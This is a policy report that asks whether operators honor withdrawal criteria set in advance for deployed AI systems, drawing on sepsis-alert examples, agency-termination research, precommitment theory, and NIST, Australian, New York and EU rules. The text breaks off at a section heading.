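# Whether Withdrawal Criteria Set in Advance for Deployed AI Systems Are Honored

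## What a withdrawal criterion is and what counts as honoring it

A withdrawal criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when an operator (the organization that runs an AI system and would have to switch it off) must stop using the system. Governments and companies sometimes set such criteria. A city might license a camera system for only two years, a hospital might commit to dropping a diagnostic model if its error rate rises above a set level, and a ministry might forbid any system that lacks certain safeguards. These promises are easy to make because nobody depends on the system yet. By the time one falls due, the system has users, a budget and people who will defend it. This report examines whether operators then switch it off.

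Few AI systems have publicly reached a withdrawal date or crossed a withdrawal threshold set in advance. Much of the evidence therefore comes from older precedents: laws that expire unless a legislature renews them, drugs that regulators approve on conditions, and installations that owners have to dismantle. Separating a criterion into its parts makes these cases easier to compare with AI systems.

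### The parts of a criterion

A complete withdrawal criterion has a trigger, a measurement, a person who decides, a default and an enforcer. A rule can look complete even if it lacks several of these.

The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply. A date trigger is a set day, and AI vendors routinely use one to retire old model versions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, records that OpenAI warns customers by email and on a public page before it retires a model, and gives them a set period to move to another. A condition trigger is something that somebody must measure or judge, such as an error rate or a missing safeguard. A rule can combine the two, as in the US federal rule that gives agencies a deadline to make certain AI systems compliant or stop using them.

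When a withdrawal criterion is a condition rather than a date, checking it requires a method that specifies what to count, over what period, and from whose data. Someone must then decide whether the condition holds, and it matters a good deal whether that person also runs the system.

The default on expiry is what happens if nobody acts. A sunset clause ends a law, agency or program on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Software usually has the opposite default and keeps running until someone stops it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, finds that AI governance instruments also stay in force by default. None currently carries the kind of expiry declaration that the paper proposes, so each has "implicit permanent validity". The proposed declaration would list the events that end a document's validity, an interval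 after which review is due regardless, and the person who must start that review. This is close to a withdrawal criterion, but it applies to documents, and nobody would be responsible for punishing neglect.

The enforcer is whoever can compel the operator to withdraw a system or penalize the operator for not doing so, such as a regulator, a court, or a customer who can stop paying. When the operator is its own enforcer, the withdrawal criterion is closer to a promise it makes to itself than to an obligation.

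Withdrawing a deployed system also differs from declining to release a new one. A developer that holds back a new model gives up revenue it hoped for, but it doesn't take away something people already use and would notice losing. The capability thresholds that frontier AI developers publish apply mostly to release decisions, so a delayed launch is weak evidence that a company would withdraw a product.

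### A sepsis alert below its line

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals run software that scans patient records and warns staff when a patient seems to be developing it. Suppose a hospital installs such an alert under a rule that has all five parts. If the alert catches fewer than 70% of sepsis cases in each of two consecutive quarters, the hospital must switch it off within 30 days. The quality office counts the cases, and a clinical committee confirms the result. If the committee has not decided by day 30, the IT department turns the alert off anyway. The hospital's board can discipline whoever leaves it on.

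The Epic Sepsis Model would have failed this rule badly. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, hundreds of US hospitals had deployed the model when researchers at a large academic center tested it and found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, yet still set off alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

The hypothetical hospital is closer to the threshold. In one quarter it treats 200 sepsis patients, and the alert flags 132 of them, or 66%. In the next, the alert flags 141 of 210, or 67%. Under the rule, the hospital must now stop using the alert.

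Whether the alert passes also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a review of medical AI, notes that billing codes, clinical criteria and doctors' judgment may pick out different groups of patients. Suppose the 200 patients were identified by clinical criteria, and billing codes find only 170, of whom the alert flagged 124. The catch rate is then 73%, and the alert passes for the same quarter in which it failed under the clinical criteria. If the rule doesn't define sepsis, the alert's defenders have a reasonable argument for keeping it when withdrawal is being decided.

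The figure also depends on how staff use the alert. Many hospitals let staff mute it for a while after it fires. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a test of the second version of Epic's model in one regional health system, modeled this muting and found that the area under the curve fell to 0.53. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The area fell because muting after early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered. An evaluation that leaves out muting would miss this drop.

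Chance also affects whether an alert meets the withdrawal criterion. With 200 independent cases a quarter, an alert whose true catch rate is 68% will fall below 70% in about 70% of quarters, but in two given consecutive quarters only about half the time. An alert whose true rate is 72% will fall below 70% in both quarters about 6% of the time. Requiring two quarters helps protect a decent alert from being withdrawn after one unlucky quarter, but it also keeps a slightly substandard one in use longer.

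The operator can also change a system's measured performance by moving the score at which the alert fires. Lowering that score catches more cases but gives nurses many more false alarms. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital team that accepted lower sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) to spare clinicians from alert fatigue. The team's goal was 80% sensitivity with a false positive rate of about 7.2%. The cutoff it chose reached 76% sensitivity and beat the false positive target. The paper presents this as close to success. The cutoff may well have been the right clinical choice, but a rule requiring withdrawal below 80% sensitivity would have called for a shutdown.

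Assume now that everyone accepts the two failing quarters, except in the row where nobody has counted. Nine things can happen.

| Outcome | What happens at the hospital | Does the alert stop? | Honored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on time | IT turns the alert off by day 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped late | IT turns it off in month nine | Yes, after a delay | Disputed |
| Extended | The committee sets a later deadline so the vendor can retrain the model | Not yet | Disputed |
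| Waived | The chief medical officer gives formal permission to run it below 70% | No | Disputed |
| Reclassified | Managers relabel the alert a "dashboard", which the rule does not cover | No | No, unless the use has really changed |
| Rewritten | The board lowers the line to 60% | No | Disputed |
| Partly withdrawn | The alert goes off on the wards and stays on in the emergency department | In part | Disputed |
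| Never measured | Nobody counts the missed cases | No | No |
| Ignored | The figures arrive and nobody acts | No | No |

Most of the disputes arise because "honored" can mean either that the hospital followed its rule or that the alert stopped. If the rule allows waivers, a hospital that grants one has followed the rule even though the alert still runs. A hospital that stops the alert late, in month nine, has broken the rule. A waiver should therefore be recorded as a failure in a count of withdrawals but not in a count of hospitals that followed their rules, and the two counts should stay separate.

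An extension deserves credit if the original rule allowed it and capped its length, and if the hospital switches the alert off when the extra time runs out without improvement. A third extension is hard to distinguish from ignoring the rule. When a board rewrites the rule, the timing is the main evidence of whether it is learning. Outsiders can see that it is if the board lowers the threshold a year early because a study shows that nurses catch the remaining cases anyway, but they can't tell if it does so in the week after the second bad quarter. Partial withdrawal can improve on the rule if the alert works well in the emergency department and poorly on the wards, but it can also be a way to keep the contract.

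Repair is the most common-sense response to a failing system, but it is hard to classify as withdrawal. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes how the team behind COMPOSER, another sepsis alert, monitored its performance and retrained the model if it fell below predefined thresholds. Those thresholds triggered maintenance, and they would count as withdrawal criteria only if the alert had to be switched off when maintenance failed. The University of Michigan instead paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Whether a pause counts as withdrawal depends on what has to be true before the alerts resume.

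*AI Debris* (2026) argues that retired systems keep influencing behavior and decisions, and warns of "paper compliance", in which governance looks strong in documents but does little in practice. Even after a clean shutdown, the hospital's old risk scores might stay in patient files, where doctors still read them. Denying the hospital credit for this would be too strict, but if an operator keeps acting on a retired system's outputs, the system is less fully withdrawn than it appears.

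### Why nobody has a rate

The rate at which withdrawal criteria are honored is the number that operators honored divided by the number that came due. Outsiders can seldom find either number, because many criteria are in unpublished contracts and internal policies. Many others never come due. If the hospital's alert catches 85% of cases for ten years, its rule may never have been tested, or it may have led the vendor to retrain the model every time the figure fell toward 72%, without outsiders seeing it.

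Among the remaining cases, breaches get more publicity than systems switched off on schedule. Imagine that 100 criteria come due and operators honor 80. Outsiders might hear of only 4 of those 80 but 10 of the 20 breaches. The visible record would then show 4 honored out of 14, or 29%, when the true rate is 80%. Unmeasured systems have the opposite effect, making the rate look higher than it is. If 40 more systems fell below lines that nobody checked, the true rate would drop to 80 out of 140, or 57%, and no archive would contain those 40.

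Studies of withdrawn systems cannot close the gap, because they leave out systems that stayed in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines algorithm abandonment as a decision from above to discontinue a harmful system, "usually due to calls from below", and distinguishes it from repair. Such cases show how pressure affects operators, but they reveal much less about operators that met their own deadlines without outside scrutiny. The evidence can support comparisons between designs, including which triggers operators honored and how those differed from the ones they did not.

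### What current guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. Three provisions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) concern withdrawal. Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or results do not fit their intended use. Manage 4.1 calls for monitoring plans that cover decommissioning. An organization could satisfy all three provisions without setting a date or numerical threshold for withdrawal.

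NIST's companion playbook of suggested actions goes further in places. The Govern 1.7 section of NIST's *Govern* mostly covers orderly shutdown, including dependent systems, data retention, and migration to a replacement. It cautions that "irregular or indiscriminate termination" may increase risk, and it suggests asking whether the person who receives complaints has authority to stop the system. NIST's *Manage* comes closest to setting a trigger. It suggests decommissioning systems that exceed risk tolerances and reviewing the thresholds for deactivation. However, each organization sets its own tolerances, and *Manage* also recommends recalibrating them as monitoring data come in. A hospital whose alert fell to 66% could follow that advice either by switching the alert off or by deciding that 66% was tolerable.

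Even a firm trigger would have limited effect for some systems. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies Govern 1.7 to large models that other developers build on. It points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot decommission the systems others have built with them. Such a developer can at most withdraw the model partially.

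Australia uses firmer language. An agency that adopts the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) must meet every criterion marked as required, including all seven on decommissioning. Under *Statement 40*, it must create a decommissioning plan that covers which components the agency will remove and why, how the shutdown will affect operations, and how to tell the people affected. Statements 41 and 42 cover the shutdown and its documentation. In the Digital Transformation Agency's list of all 148 criteria, monitoring performance against pre-defined metrics is required, while alerting requirements and rollback mechanisms are only recommended. None of the criteria sets a threshold or date at which an agency must withdraw a system. An addendum for AI agents adds steps for shutting down each agent and its memory, but it doesn't set a trigger either.

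Other Australian documents supply some of the missing parts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) suggests identifying who may stop the system and setting measurable acceptance criteria, and says agencies should be ready to disengage a system quickly when they find a problem they cannot resolve. For high-risk uses, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires a review at least every 12 months, reported to a board or senior executive. This date trigger only prompts a review, and the system keeps running if the review reaches no decision. An agency could assemble a full withdrawal criterion from these documents, but they do not require it to.

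People who have thought about whether operators honor such criteria give four answers. Some say inertia prevents withdrawal, because by the time a criterion is met, too many people need the system. Others say operators will honor a criterion that has a clear trigger, a default of stopping and an outside enforcer, but not a vague promise. A third group thinks criteria should stay revisable, because operators now know more about the system than whoever wrote the criteria did. A fourth group values the review that criteria force, because the operator has to justify keeping the system whether or not it ends up switching it off.

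## The view that institutions outlast their end dates

The argument from inertia comes from political scientists who study program termination, the deliberate ending of government agencies, programs and policies. Early scholars in the field thought it hardly ever happened. According to the argument, if a legislature can't get rid of an agency whose purpose has gone, a hospital is unlikely to switch off software that its staff use every day because it has met a withdrawal criterion set three years earlier.

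The US Federal Energy Administration is the kind of case this view describes. The government set up a first version of it in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and expected to need it for a couple of years. According to Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976), the agency then took on a new purpose, energy independence, which had no obvious end.

### Kaufman's count

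For *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, listed the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Of about 175 agencies, 27 had gone. The rest had survived the Depression, a world war and half a century of elections. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts the loss at 15%, which works out at roughly 0.3% of agencies a year.

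Kaufman called this a pilot investigation and admitted that the choice of agencies was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Many of the 1923 agencies did the basic work of a state, which governments seldom stop doing. Even so, the count put numbers on what people who worked with government already believed.

### Why ending a program is hard

Eugene Bardach and Peter deLeon supplied much of the explanation. DeLeon (1977) wrote in *A theory of termination in the policy process* that scholars had neglected termination because it is "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult".

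Closing a program is politically difficult because the people who would lose from it organize, while those who would gain mostly don't. Staff lose their jobs and clients lose a service, and they all know it in advance. The savings go to taxpayers, who would each get very little and may never hear about it. The law often helps the losers too. Staff may have tenure, clients may be able to sue, and an agency created by statute usually needs another statute to end it.

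Ending a program also means admitting that it failed, or at least that the money could have gone elsewhere. Bardach argued that politicians dislike admitting this and that they get more credit for starting programs than for closing them.

Reformers can buy off those who would lose from a closure, but this costs money. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, draw on Bardach and others to list what a closure may require: severance pay, help with relocation, compensation for the agency's constituents, and spending on other politicians' priorities in exchange for their votes. In US data for 1946 to 1997, they found that a federal budget balance $100 billion better was associated with a roughly 50% higher risk of termination, although one would expect governments to close more agencies when money is short.

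DeLeon's remedy was to give agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the deficient ones. A withdrawal criterion with no outside enforcer depends on the same kind of incentive, which is hard to create because the operator would have to gain more from switching a system off than from keeping it.

### Staw's investment experiment

Managers may hang on to a failing project even when no interest group is pressing them to keep it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw proposed that people put more into a failing course of action when they chose it themselves, because stopping would show that they had chosen badly. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

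Staw gave 240 business undergraduates the role of an executive at a company with two struggling divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a different executive had already chosen. Within each half, some students then read several years of later results in which the chosen division recovered, and others read results in which it kept declining. Every student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

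Students whose own first choice had gone wrong gave that division about $13 million, while the other three groups gave it around $9 million on average. The difference came from having made the decision. There can be good reasons to put more money into a struggling division, but students who had inherited the same bad results from someone else gave it less.

This suggests that the manager who bought an AI system is the wrong person to judge whether it has failed. However, the students were spending imaginary money and had no stopping rule, so the experiment shows how people behave when they have to decide from scratch whether to continue. A written threshold might reduce the effect by making the decision less personal, or the manager might find reasons why the threshold doesn't apply.

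The finding has also been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists two attempts. Białek and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt got mixed results in 2022. Two attempts are too few to dismiss escalation, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the size of Staw's original result.

Research closer to working life gives some support to the practical advice. Dunegan tested it in a functioning organization and found conditional support for having one person make the initial decision and another make the later ones. The study found no support for a second proposed remedy, reducing the risk of project failure. Schmidt (1996) studied decisions about failing product-development projects and found that commitment generally fell from one stage to the next. But it was generally higher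 among people who were personally responsible, and this gap did not shrink as the project went on, so people who start a bad project seem to be slower to give up on it.

### How many agencies die

Kaufman's count was the main evidence that agencies last for a quarter of a century. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, then tracked every US federal agency created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual, except for some categories such as advisory bodies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis reports this as 62%, but the counts give 59%, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study.

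The two studies cover different lengths of time, so annual rates make a fairer comparison. Lewis's data include 251 terminations over about 6,500 agency-years, or about 3.8% a year, which is roughly twelve times Kaufman's rate.

Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman drew the sample. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 is missing from both the 1923 list and the 1973 list, so its closure isn't counted. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations created between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal, and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman's lists would have missed all of those short-lived organizations. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable. The agencies on the 1923 list had mostly survived their riskiest years already.

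The rest of the dispute is about what counts as termination. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone isn't enough, and neither is a transfer of the whole agency into a larger one. The rule still counts many agencies as terminated even though their work continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. The Federal Energy Administration would count as terminated too, although Congress gave its work to the new Department of Energy when it abolished the agency in 1977. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up a function it has taken on.

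Individual programs are terminated less often than agencies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programs created from 1971 onward in *After Enactment* (2010). According to a Niskanen Center discussion of their work, a program in its first ten years had a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing substantially or ending, but only a 1% chance of ending. About 15% had ended within 20 years. Substantial change was therefore several times as common as termination. If AI withdrawal criteria follow the same pattern, operators will more often modify a failing system or rewrite its criteria than switch it off.

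The right rate to compare against depends on what a withdrawal criterion is supposed to end, which is usually the tool rather than the task. A hospital that turns off its sepsis alert still has to look for sepsis, and if it installs a better alert the next day, it has honored its rule. On that view, Lewis's generous definition suits AI systems fairly well, except when the replacement is the old model under a new product name.

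### Political turnover and age

All of Lewis's figures are consistent with pessimism about withdrawal criteria, because an agency can be terminated without having met any criterion. Lewis found that the risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the full control of the other. Berry, Burden and Howell similarly found that programs were more likely to end as the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had enacted them.

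The US terminations of 2025 fit this account. Within months of taking office, the second Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which was more than 60 years old, and moved its remaining work into the State Department. The agency was dismantled because its opponents had won an election, not because an end date had arrived or a performance figure had crossed a threshold set in advance.

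Lewis's statistical models contain no measure of how well agencies did their jobs, so we can't tell from them whether politics matters more than performance. Failure does sometimes end an agency. Carpenter and Lewis cite the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which the government abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis. But a national scandal puts much more pressure on a government to act than an error rate two points over a limit does.

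The New Deal organizations also fit poorly with a theory based on turnover. Boin and colleagues found that Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the ones that ended, although Democrats had created them all. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, abolished none. Eight of the 63 were relief organizations for the poor and unemployed, and these lasted about 8 years on average, against 31 for the rest. They ended when the emergency did, which suggests that governments can stop doing something once the need for it has visibly passed. Boin and colleagues think formal end dates had little to do with these closures.

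Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age: it starts low, peaks at around five years, and then declines. The older view was that the risk is highest when an agency is new and falls steadily as it gathers allies. The exact timing of the peak is uncertain, because one of their models could not separate a peak at year two from one at year five. Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare and conspicuous failures. Closing an agency is difficult and nearly impossible to reverse, so they wait for more evidence before they act. If the agency gets through this period without a disaster, they have some reason to leave it alone.

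If AI systems followed the same curve, a criterion that came due in the first few years would be more likely to be honored than one that came due in year fifteen. But learning how well an AI system works is a different problem, because a hospital can count missed sepsis cases every quarter instead of waiting for a scandal. Regular measurement reduces the value of waiting to see how the system performs, provided that someone does the counting.

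### From agencies to AI triggers

According to the argument from inertia, public programs persist because of general causes that also apply to AI systems, so operators will not honor withdrawal criteria for AI.

Government functions last and programs usually do, but many agencies created since 1946 have not. Glor (2013) compared mortality rates across published studies of organizations, expecting the highest rates in the private sector, but found the highest average in the US federal government. Some of those federal deaths were mergers and reorganizations, but it is still hard to defend calling agencies "immortal".

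Research on tax breaks casts doubt on the claim that the causes are general. Haselswerdt (2014), in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*, compared federal tax breaks and spending programs created between 1974 and 2003 and found that the tax breaks were more likely to be eliminated. Among tax breaks, the narrowly targeted ones were more vulnerable than those that benefited the public, although they should be very hard to remove if concentrated beneficiaries protect a policy. Having a few devoted beneficiaries seems to protect a policy less than having many. For AI, this would make a specialist tool in one department easier to withdraw than a chatbot that half the country uses. The evidence also comes largely from the United States, where divided government gives an agency's defenders extra chances to block its closure. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) describe a line of statistical research on termination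 that uses American data.

Some of the same causes apply to AI systems. If the hypothetical hospital withdrew its sepsis alert, the vendor would lose a contract, the team that runs the alert would lose its project, and the executive who bought it would have to explain the purchase. The patients who would gain are the ones whose sepsis the alert misses, and they don't know who they are. This fits the theory of concentrated losers and diffuse winners. But the burden of keeping a bad system can be concentrated too, as it was on the nurses whose complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts.

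The legal obstacles to ending an AI system are mostly weaker than those to ending a government agency. Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by executive action. Most AI systems are deployed through a purchase decision or a contract, so they are closer to the second, less protected group. A single manager can often turn one off without legislative approval. The cost of replacement may deter the manager, since staff and other software come to rely on the system. When a vendor retires an old model, the usual incentives reverse, because the company making the decision also saves the cost of running it. Regular retirements of old models are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would withdraw a product that still made money.

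Most of the agencies in these studies had no end criterion, so their survival does not show that such criteria are ignored, even if AI systems share every one of these causes. A withdrawal criterion is meant to make it easier to withdraw a system, by giving opponents something to cite and sparing the decision-maker some of the blame. The termination research touches only briefly on whether it does.

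Lewis estimated that agencies designed to be temporary had about 3.7 times the risk of termination of other agencies. Boin and colleagues looked for a similar effect among the New Deal organizations, 11 of which had a sunset clause in the form of a cutoff date or a fixed budget. Those 11 lasted 21.6 years on average and the others 29.8, but the effect was not statistically significant. With only 11 cases, this result is little evidence either way on whether end dates work. The estimated increase in risk from a sunset clause was about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a fourfold increase, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one Lewis found.

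Boin and colleagues speculate that an end date might protect an organization for a while, because its critics see no point in attacking something that is due to close anyway. They also speculate that the end date might have served mainly to calm critics when the organization was founded. Both possibilities should worry anyone who writes withdrawal criteria, because a city council that bought a camera system with a promise to drop it after two years could get the same protection from critics.

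Neither study recorded whether the temporary agencies closed on time. An agency planned for two years that closed after nine would help make temporary agencies look short-lived, even though it overran its end date by seven years. The research gives good reasons to expect resistance when a withdrawal criterion is met, especially if the people who chose the system also decide its future, but it doesn't show how often that resistance succeeds. The sunset clauses that US states attach to their agencies are a more direct test.

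## The view that a well-designed trigger binds

People who favor binding triggers can accept nearly everything in the argument from inertia. The resistance it describes is predictable, so whoever writes the rule can plan for it by making it harder to keep the system than to withdraw it. On this view, a clear trigger, a default of stopping and an outside enforcer would have made it much harder for agencies to continue after they had served their purpose.

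### Why a good rule becomes unattractive

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but the planner will predictably want to abandon it later, without having learned anything new. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave flood plains as an example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses on land that floods, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees there. Once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better choice. Builders foresee this, so they ignore the announcement, and the government ends up paying for levees that nobody would have needed if the houses had gone elsewhere.

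The officials in this example are neither foolish nor corrupt. Earlier arguments for binding governments to rules relied on such failings. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* mentions two: policymakers have poor information and imperfect tools, and central banks may like the revenue from creating money. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on either. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require one group to exploit another.

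An AI system can create the same problem. Suppose a city agency buys a model to screen benefit claims and announces that it will withdraw the model if it wrongly flags more than 5% of honest claimants. If the vendor and the caseworkers believe the announcement, the vendor will work harder on accuracy and the caseworkers will keep up the manual method. Three years later, the agency has moved its caseworkers to other jobs and the error rate has reached 6%. Withdrawing the model would now mean months of late payments, so even an honest manager may prefer to keep it. A vendor that expected this would have had little reason to fix the errors.

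Time inconsistency, unlike the escalation of commitment among students in Staw's experiment, doesn't require the agency's manager to have a personal stake in the original choice. Replacing the manager might prevent escalation of commitment but wouldn't prevent time inconsistency, because the new manager would face the same late payments.

### Precommitment

The usual remedy is precommitment, which means removing or penalizing the tempting option in advance. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up freedom of action can strengthen negotiators, because others then have to take their threats and promises seriously. The benefit agency's vendor would have taken the 5% line more seriously if the agency had been unable to ignore it.

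Social theorist Jon Elster built *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) around the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death. He fills his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. Elster counts a decision as binding oneself only if it causes some change in the outside world that makes a change of mind harder to act on, as the ropes do, however firm the decision is. A license that expires would pass this test, but a hospital policy to switch off a sepsis alert fails it if the hospital can ignore the policy without consequence.

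Governments have used precommitment on a large scale. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes its importance for monetary policy, bank regulation and taxation. Many governments have handed control of interest rates to central bankers whom they can't easily dismiss, partly to stop themselves from cutting rates before an election. The equivalent for AI would be to give the withdrawal decision to someone who wouldn't lose by it.

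### What the operator does on the trigger date

In a simple model, the operator picks the cheapest of three courses on the trigger date, so the trigger binds only if withdrawing costs less than breaching the rule or getting a waiver. Withdrawing costs the value that the system would have brought in, plus the cost of switching to something else. Breaching the rule costs the penalty multiplied by the chance of enforcement. A waiver costs whatever the operator spends to get one.

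A hypothetical operator that withdrew its system would lose $1.8 million in value and pay $1.2 million to switch, for a total cost of $3.0 million. The penalty for breach is $5 million.

| Situation | Withdraw | Breach | Waiver | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of enforcement, no waivers | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | Not available | Breach |
| 80% chance of enforcement, no waivers | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | Not available | Withdraw |
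| 80% chance of enforcement, waivers on request | $3.0 million | $4.0 million | $0.2 million | Waiver |

The penalty deters breach only if enforcement is more than 60% likely, even though it looks large compared with the cost of withdrawal. When waivers are easy to obtain, better enforcement only increases the number of waivers.

Raising the fee for a waiver affects withdrawals less than the choice of who grants it. Suppose an operator isn't sure of getting a waiver and will withdraw if the authority refuses. Applying costs $0.2 million and saves $3.0 million if it succeeds, so it is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above 7%. Nearly every operator will therefore apply, and the share that withdraws will depend on how often the authority refuses.

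A criterion can also stop binding without anyone weakening it, because withdrawal tends to get more expensive as dependence on the system grows. Suppose withdrawal costs $1 million in the first year and $1 million more each year after. An expected penalty of $4 million is enough to deter a breach in year three, when withdrawal costs $3 million, but not in year five, when it costs $5 million.

The model treats the operator as a single calculating party, but few organizations act like one. Many obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. On the other hand, a manager whose career depends on the system may resist withdrawing it even when withdrawal would save the organization money, because the penalty for keeping it comes out of someone else's budget.

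### If the system lapses unless renewed

In the arrangement described so far, an operator that does nothing keeps its system unless somebody else notices the breach, proves it and punishes it. Suppose instead that the system runs under a license that expires on the trigger date. The operator then loses the system by default, and to keep it must either win a renewal or run it without a license. Running without a license is easier to catch than running with too many errors, because an inspector only has to check a date. If this raises the chance of enforcement from 30% to 90%, the expected cost of breach rises from $1.5 million to $4.5 million.

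When a regulator has a backlog or a committee can't agree, a system ordinarily keeps running, but under an expiring license it stops. That will sometimes shut down a useful system for no good reason, which gives whoever issues the licenses a motive to renew them automatically.

Automatic renewal would defeat the purpose, because in the model a renewal that costs $0.2 million and is never refused is just a cheap waiver. Under the changed default, a system can't stay in use unless somebody approves it by a set date, but this doesn't ensure that the person looks closely.

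### Expiring credentials and contracts

A vendor that serves a model over the internet can give each customer a digital key that expires on a set date. The customer's software then can't connect, and nobody at the customer has to decide to switch it off. But the issuer can restore access within minutes by sending a new key. A vendor that charges for each use will usually want to send one, and an operator that issues its own keys can renew them whenever it likes. An expiring key therefore binds best when a third party controls renewal, though it doesn't bind at all if the operator holds a copy of the model that runs without a key.

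New York has enacted something like an expiring license in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers may not deploy or operate such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. But the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts as contents of the statement, although the state office in charge can ask for more. A developer could therefore renew on time however badly its model was performing. Letting the statement lapse wouldn't automatically shut down the model either, because the office has to give notice and hold a hearing before it acts.

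A contract can let the customer leave without an exit fee if the system's error rate exceeds a set limit. This makes withdrawal cheaper for the customer and puts the vendor's revenue at risk. But the clause only permits the customer to leave, and the managers who would make that decision may be the people who most want to keep the system. The customer and vendor can also amend the clause whenever both prefer to carry on. People the system misjudges aren't parties to the contract and usually can't object.

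### A regulator's power to order withdrawal

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, creates an outside enforcer. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act, it must tell the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority itself must restrict the system or take it off the national market.

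Article 20 of the EU AI Act puts a similar duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 20 and the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities can use Article 79 mainly against practices that the Act bans and against breaches of its transparency rules.

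The EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in the largest online platforms. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the office charge these companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they defy an order. For a company that takes in $365 million a year, the maximum is $50,000 a day. At that rate, it would have paid $3.0 million after 60 days, the full cost of withdrawal in the hypothetical case. An operator can accept a single fine and keep its system running, but daily charges add up until continuing costs more than withdrawing.

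The amended Act also lets a company offer commitments that the AI Office can make binding, but only if the company is already under investigation. A developer could offer a withdrawal criterion in this way and then face daily penalties for ignoring it. This is probably the closest current law comes to letting a developer bind itself in advance.

The authority that issued a withdrawal order can lift it, and other member states or the European Commission can object to it within three months. If the Commission finds the order unjustified, the member state has to lift it, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. These checks protect companies from a single overzealous authority, but they also give companies more places to fight withdrawal.

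A larger gap is that the Act, apart from its outright bans, will not apply to most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates unless their designs change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that started using a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk rules, and would have a reason not to improve it.

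### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

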